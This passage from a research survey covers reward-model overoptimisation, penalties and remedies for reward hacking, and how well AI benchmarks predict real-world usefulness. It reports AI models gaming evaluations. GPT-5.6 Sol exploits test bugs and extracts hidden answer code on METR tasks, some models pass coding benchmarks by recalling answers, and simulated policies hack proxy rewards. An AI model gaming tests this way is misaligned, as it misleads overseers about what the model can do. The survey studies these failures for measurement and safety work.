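They also prove a more hopeful result about limited optimisation. For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure that together give a better result than the best uninformed policy. They assume that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level in advance.

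Aouad and colleagues use a similar model but assume that the values of possible answers follow a bell curve. A proxy trained on m comparisons relevant to a question can't raise the average value by more than √(2 ln(1 + 2m)) standard deviations. This limit is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

The two models differ most in what happens when the proxy carries no useful information. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the agent gets an average answer, so optimising the proxy mostly wastes effort. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent does much worse than it would by acting at random, because it is skilled enough to reach bad outcomes that random behaviour almost never produces.

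## How far a proxy can be optimised: measurements and limits

The models in the previous section imply that optimising an imperfect proxy can help at first and do harm later, but a developer can't work out from them where to stop. Researchers have looked for that point in experiments, many of them with chatbots, by optimising a proxy and checking the results against a score they trust more.

### Reward models and KL divergence

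Nobody can rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers train a second model to predict the ratings. People first compare pairs of answers to the same question. A reward model then learns to score single answers, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. With a lead of 2 points, it is 88%.

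A developer can optimise these scores by reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot, or by best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Researchers often measure how far either method has moved the chatbot by the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y))

where p(y) is the new probability of answer y and q(y) the original one. If a chatbot used to say yes half the time and now says yes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Beyond the first few answers, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many.

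### Two curves with a peak

Measuring quality at many points during optimisation would take a huge number of human ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a chatbot with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

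The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α mostly sets how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly the curve bends down. The score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βe^(α/β − 1).

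The table uses invented coefficients: α = 1 for best-of-n, α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β = 0.25 for both.

| KL divergence (nats) | Answers per question for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.01 |

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 4 nats of divergence and has lost its whole gain by 16 nats. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 16 nats and would lose its gain only at about 121. Gao and colleagues found the same contrast in their real runs, where reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same effect, so a given number of nats doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure under both methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

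Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

These are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much more erratic. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy scored 10 of the chatbot's answers, the highest-scoring one was a sponge. Out of 100 answers, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

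### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every proxy size while β shrank as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 to 55 nats and raises the best gain from 1.01 to 1.48.

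More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't. A larger chatbot (6 billion parameters) gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gaussian noise alone could not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

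The synthetic gold score doesn't measure a second gap, between what raters choose and what people want. If raters prefer answers that only sound right, a gold model trained on their choices will score those answers highly, and its score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Reward models also resemble one another, so the gold model may share some of the proxy's errors, and its score won't reveal them. The gold model can also be exploited. In a similar experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit their gold model, so they left out a comparison run trained directly on it.

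### How much optimisation the data supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one, in which the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed.

The argument treats optimisation as picking one answer from many whose true values follow a bell curve. For large N, the best of N such values is on average about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best of N answers uses about ln N nats, so a limit of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers and a gain of at most √(2K). The data also limits N. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the optimiser can't do better than the best of those 2M. Only answers relevant to the question at hand count, so m relevant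 comparisons give the limit of √(2 ln(1 + 2m)) from the previous section.

Divergence is useful only until the first limit reaches the second, at K = ln(1 + 2m).

| Relevant comparisons | Divergence the data supports (nats) | Largest possible gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 14.5 | 5.4 |

Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of divergence, since ln 10 is about 2.3. In best-of-n, those extra nats correspond to drawing ten times as many answers per question. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons less than doubles the divergence the data can support and raises the largest possible gain by 38%.

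Ten times the data may support even less than 2.3 more nats. To show that a proxy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a dataset that compares every pair in a fixed set of answers. With this design, a million comparisons can rank only about 1,400 answers, and ten times the data supports 1.15 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one reached with best-of-n on 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) had an R² of 0.992. Curves proportional to √M and M fitted far worse, at 0.803 and 0.571, so returns clearly diminish. But plain ln M fitted about as well, at 0.990, because √(ln M) is almost a straight line when plotted against ln M over this range. For the two larger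 proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M when the labels were free of noise. Adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels lowered R² to between 0.947 and 0.963.

The law describes the best gain available but not the decline after that peak. Because it gives only the slope and not the starting point, a developer still has to find the peak once with a trusted score before working out what more data would add. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the law with human preferences or actual training. Their second optimisation method only imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning by reweighting answers the chatbot has already written.

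### Correlation under a base policy

A developer may also want a guarantee that optimisation won't make things worse. *Correlated Proxies* derives one for proxies that have a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, such as the chatbot before optimisation or, for self-driving cars, a model of ordinary human driving.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the proxy by improving the true reward, by increasing the remainder, or both. How much it can increase the remainder depends on how far it departs from the base policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure by the chi-squared divergence,

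χ² = average of (new frequency / base frequency) − 1

with the average taken over what the new policy does. The average remainder can rise by at most √χ². If the proxy rises by g, the true reward must therefore rise by at least

(g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so it no longer guarantees a gain. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, χ² is infinite.

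The bound gives a reason to subtract a χ² penalty from the proxy during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes, and on a chatbot, where a large reward model provided the gold score. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. Cars trained on the proxy alone blocked a slip road, which let traffic already on the motorway move faster. In the table, higher (less negative) true rewards are better.

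| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Training on the proxy alone produced policies much worse than the base policy in all four settings. With the χ² penalty, the policies for traffic and blood glucose achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation they achieved only 11%, because the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and recovering an omitted goal is harder than avoiding harm.

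Penalising divergence from the base policy in the states reached, rather than only in the actions taken, matters when small changes in behaviour add up. A glucose controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and the only remaining choice is between χ² and KL divergence.

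The choice between a KL and a χ² penalty matters a lot for rare answers. If an answer that used to appear once in a million times now appears once in a hundred, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, which a developer would hardly notice, while χ² is about 100. Even so, the chatbot's results with the two penalties differed by much less than the variation between runs.

### Why a KL penalty looked like early stopping

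Gao and colleagues found less benefit from penalties. In their runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. Whatever the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, so adding a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run earlier.

The two studies make different comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues compare a penalised run with an unpenalised one that has gone well past its peak, which stopping early would also have beaten. Gao and colleagues compare runs at the same divergence. The chatbot column above is consistent with both studies, because a KL penalty that only halted optimisation near the chatbot's peak would still score far higher than the proxy alone.

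The χ² penalty on states could do more than stop a run early, because it changes which departures from the base policy are penalised least. Laidlaw and colleagues' results support this, since the penalty on states produced a large gain on the blood glucose task, where the penalty on actions failed at every strength they tried. But neither study compared the penalty on states with stopping at the best point, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings.

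Laidlaw and colleagues also report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way, so the table shows best-case results.

### Training against the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make that criticism and propose a stricter approach. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a proxy gain of g, the worst case is a true gain of

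r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This bound is never lower than the earlier one. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, it guarantees 0.8 instead of 0.5, because nothing else can change when a departure raises the proxy as much as its size permits.

In the same kinds of simulation, Liu, Sun and Zheng's policies had better worst-case results than the χ² method and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case results are unsurprising, since the policies were trained for the worst case. The worst-case calculation also leaves out runs in which a policy did things the base policy never does, where the worst case has no limit. It also needs a value for the correlation r, and they picked the one with the best worst-case result. This doesn't require the true reward, but it doesn't estimate the correlation either.

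The more useful finding for practice may be that training one neural network for longer made the χ² method more robust. The method uses this network to estimate how far the policy has moved. The original version trained it too little, so policies could drift into unfamiliar situations without a large enough penalty.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies cautious ways to combine the scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two of them, taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and answer B scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A has the higher average, but B wins under the lowest-score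 rule because its lowest score is 0.5 and A's is 0.1.

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the experiments by Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules can substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy. Noise is where one would expect ensembles to do best. If each of k models has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation c, the variance of the average error is

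s² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging five models cuts the error variance by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 40% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can cut the variance by more than half.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some kinds of exploitation survived because every member made the same error. If all the models overrate long answers, for example, no rule for combining their scores will fix the problem. Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that an ensemble improved their chatbot's true score only slightly.

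### Repairing the proxy with fresh feedback

New human feedback can correct errors that all the existing reward models share, because people judge the answers that optimisation has found, including kinds that were too rare to appear in earlier comparisons.

Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each. If every stage follows the same curve, the total gain is

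k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is βd ln k more than in a single stage. In the invented example, covering a distance of 4 in two stages instead of one would raise the gain from 1.01 to 1.71. This is a calculation and not a measurement. It also can't hold for very short stages, because it would then promise an unlimited gain.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests a method that keeps a human-written proxy and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains a policy on the current proxy, compares that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and updates the correction. The update is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, and otherwise to favour lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better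 one. With the traffic proxy, a few comparisons between blocked slip roads and normal driving could be enough to remove the reward for blocking.

Repair matched or beat every alternative by the end on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and a toy problem, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and penalties of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. Repair also worked with poor reference policies, even random ones, where staying close to the reference helps little.

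This is the strongest evidence for any of these remedies in such simulations, but the preferences came from the true reward, not from people, and the averages cover only three runs per method. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained for longer on the repaired proxy, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task.

### Stopping on a held-out gold score

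The most direct remedy is to measure the gold score on held-out questions at intervals during training and stop when it peaks. This works whatever is wrong with the proxy, as long as the gold score is sound.

The stopping point needn't be exact, because the curve is flat near its peak. In the best-of-n example, drawing about 1,400 answers per question instead of the ideal 147 loses only 6% of the gain. Grading is the expensive part. By Lehr's rule, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot takes about 1,600 graded answers from each, so checking 20 versions that precisely takes about 32,000.

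Reusing the same questions saves effort but gradually turns the held-out score into another proxy. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a team tries 500 models that all guess at random. Each model's score has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the best of the 500 will score about 55% by luck.

A team that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next can inflate its score far more. It could reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then let all 500 vote on each question. Each model would then be right slightly more than half the time on the test, and the vote would add up these small advantages. The combined model would score about 71% on the test but still only 50% on new questions. Keeping changes that raised the score and dropping those that lowered it has a milder version of this effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*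 (2015) warns that reusing test data in this way easily leads to overfitting, and gives an algorithm that can check a large number of adaptively chosen hypotheses while avoiding this problem.

A simpler method, the Ladder, releases less information. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that the Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the voting example, almost none of the team's 500 attempts would clear the margin, so the team would learn almost nothing from them and couldn't tell which models to reverse.

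The formal guarantee is weak for small tests. The textbook's proof uses a margin of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for n questions and k attempts. That is 24 percentage points for 500 attempts on 1,000 questions, which is more than most real improvements. The margin falls to 2.7 points with a million questions. *The Ladder* (2015), which introduced the method, is more reassuring about ordinary practice. It concludes that people who use a held-out set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best are already following much the same rule.

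Using a proxy to decide when to stop a single training run optimises it only mildly, because the developer checks the score perhaps 20 times and successive versions of a chatbot make many of the same mistakes. Even if their mistakes were independent, the highest score among 20 equally good versions would be too high by about 1.9 standard errors on average. This rarely leads to a bad stopping point, but the developer should grade the chosen version again on questions not used to choose it, to get a score without this bias.

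## AI benchmarks as proxies for results in use

Even a carefully guarded held-out score measures only how well a model does on test questions. Most people want to know whether someone who uses the model gets more done, and finding out takes a field study with real users and tasks over weeks or months. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, can score a new model within days. Researchers have rarely measured both benchmark scores and results in use for the same kind of work, so the evidence on how well the scores predict the results comes from a handful of studies, mostly in biology and software.

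### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025 the leading language models did better than experts on several biology benchmarks, and many people feared that the models would help amateurs make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, chosen for their benchmark scores.

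The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). On cell culture alone, the success rate was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% with internet only (p = 0.059). After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with language models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

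Language models probably helped novices more with written questions than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.) In the laboratory trial, the intervals for the core sequence and for a typical task both have an upper limit of 2.62. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants and tasks.

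Low power explains part of the laboratory result. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would finish the core sequence. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its result is therefore consistent with either no help or a moderate amount. The intermediate steps are a denser measure, and they suggest that the models helped a little. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps and slightly behind at the last step of the DNA task.

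Participants who used the models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at suggesting the right materials.

Novices may also have failed to get the best help the models could give. Two in five never uploaded an image, for example. Heavier users were no more successful, but people who got stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from heavier use. In the study of written questions, novices with a model often scored about as well as the model did alone, or better, so they could evidently get good answers when someone else had written the question. In the laboratory they had to work out what to ask and notice when an answer was wrong.

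Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks measure the wrong skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques that are hard to describe in text. But a lack of manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because the models helped most with growing cells, a very hands-on task, and did not help people finish the DNA task, which depends heavily on choosing the right sequences. It seems more likely that benchmarks overstate the help because they supply a clear question, which a novice in a laboratory doesn't have.

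### Experienced programmers

The best-known field trial in software comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 tasks in projects they knew well, then randomly decided for each task whether the programmers could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

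Leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had also found that AI sped programmers up, by 21% in one case and 56% in another. The 56% speedup was for building a very basic web server, which is more like a benchmark problem than like work on a large, old project.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither result was statistically significant. Many programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

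A study can miss a real benefit if programmers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 17%, but the programmer will show no saving if they submit only the other two-thirds. METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, deliberately assumed large benefits for the missing tasks and programmers and estimated a saving of about 20%.

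Surveys are easier to run but hard to trust, since the programmers in the first trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

A newer design compares people using different AI models, so no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and had them make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The study was a pilot with a single task that had a clear numerical score, so it falls somewhere between a benchmark and a field study.

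### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code) and is counted as solving the problem if the project then passes a set of tests the model hasn't seen. In practice, a patch is useful only if the project's maintainers accept it.

Whitfill and three colleagues at METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. To adjust for inconsistent judgement, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than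 the test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score on the 500-problem benchmark would be 83.6%. The best models had already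 reached 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

Some models did pass such problems, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's release notes. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Training on the answers raises the score without making a model more useful, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

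OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. By the time of the audit, top scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 27.4% of the 731 tasks were judged broken in an automated review with a final human check, and 34.1% in a separate review by software engineers. By these estimates, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score between 66% and 73%, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered the unstated requirements.

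METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good patches, but OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model had trouble with, where flawed tests are likely to be common. METR's maintainers found a valid patch that the tests had rejected for only 1 of 27 problems, and METR assumed in its main analysis that this never happens. So the tests can be too strict for the hardest problems even while they are too lenient for most.

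### From written code to software people use

An accepted patch is still several steps away from software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved changes to a project), rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

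Someone who predicted releases from commits using the pre-AI ratio would have expected a rise of 180%, six times the actual rise. The surrogacy condition fails here because AI changes the ratio of releases to commits. With autonomous agents, programmers made fewer than half as many releases per commit as before.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of such a model, let c be the amount of coding and h the amount of other human work, both equal to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight:

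output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If coding rises to 2.8 and the human work stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

The programmers chose when to adopt the tools, so other changes in their work may explain some of the increase. AI can also inflate the number of commits directly, for instance if people split the same work into smaller commits. Established software showed little sign of a surge. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that the median number of releases among the 1,500 most downloaded Python packages stayed at five or six a year from 2018 to 2025. This measure would miss new projects and larger releases.

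Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage. Usage is closer to what matters than commits are, but it is still an imperfect measure. People have limited time for apps, so better apps could replace worse ones without changing the total.

Measuring output in the field can also overstate the benefit of AI. Epoch AI points out that without AI, engineers would build less or build something different. The time they would have needed to write the same code by hand is therefore an upper limit on the time AI saved them.

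### How the scoring rule changes the result

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or breaks the rules of the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

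| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheating matters so much because only a few long tasks determine the result. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is below, exactly or above 16 hours, respectively. In the last case, if the test has few longer tasks, it can't show how far above 16 hours the horizon is.

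The right way to count cheating depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants working software gains nothing from a program that passes the tests only by cheating, so counting cheating as failure makes sense for predicting usefulness. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate what the model could do. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

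OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough comparison between benchmark results and real work. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably below four hours, compared with 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks under the standard rule. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and OpenAI estimated both the length of each task and the agents' success. The success rates had risen from 23% and 13% in March, so agents were improving quickly at real work too.

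Benchmark results also depend on which scores an analyst combines and how. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate that progress in the company's models had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

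### The case for benchmarks

Field studies are too slow to replace benchmarks. The biology trial used about 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Two new models came out during the trial. Benchmarks also give every model the same tasks, whereas METR's programmers changed which tasks they submitted as the tools improved.

Defenders can also accept that benchmarks exaggerate how useful models are and still use them to choose between models, which only requires ranking them correctly. METR itself says its study of patches is no reason to stop comparing models this way. The results give this argument some support, since among the four Anthropic models, newer ones generally passed more tests and maintainers generally accepted more of their patches.

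The ranking is less reliable when scores are close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and its successor, Claude Opus 4, on 60, but maintainers accepted barely more of its patches. GPT-5 passed on 61 but wrote noticeably worse code than Claude Opus 4. Because of the restriction of range described earlier, a benchmark can separate models a year apart and still be a poor guide to choosing among the current leaders.

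Cheating can also change how models rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard rule, but would be far ahead if its cheating counted as success.

To test the defence properly, researchers would have to measure many models on the same work and check whether those with higher scores help people more. Five models are too few, because an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 20 models, the interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. METR's pilot has a suitable design, but it compared only two models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, on one task. Researchers could extend it to more models and to tasks without a numerical score. They could also ask maintainers to review patches from models with nearly equal scores, since buyers have to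 choose between such models.

A repeat of the biology trial with newer models would test whether higher scores on biology questions lead to more success in the laboratory. By Lehr's rule, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate would take about 330 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the first trial. Researchers could use smaller groups if they counted completed intermediate steps, but they would then need evidence that getting further leads to finishing. If people using much higher-scoring models did no better than people using the 2025 ones, that would be strong evidence against using those benchmarks even to rank models by how much they help novices.
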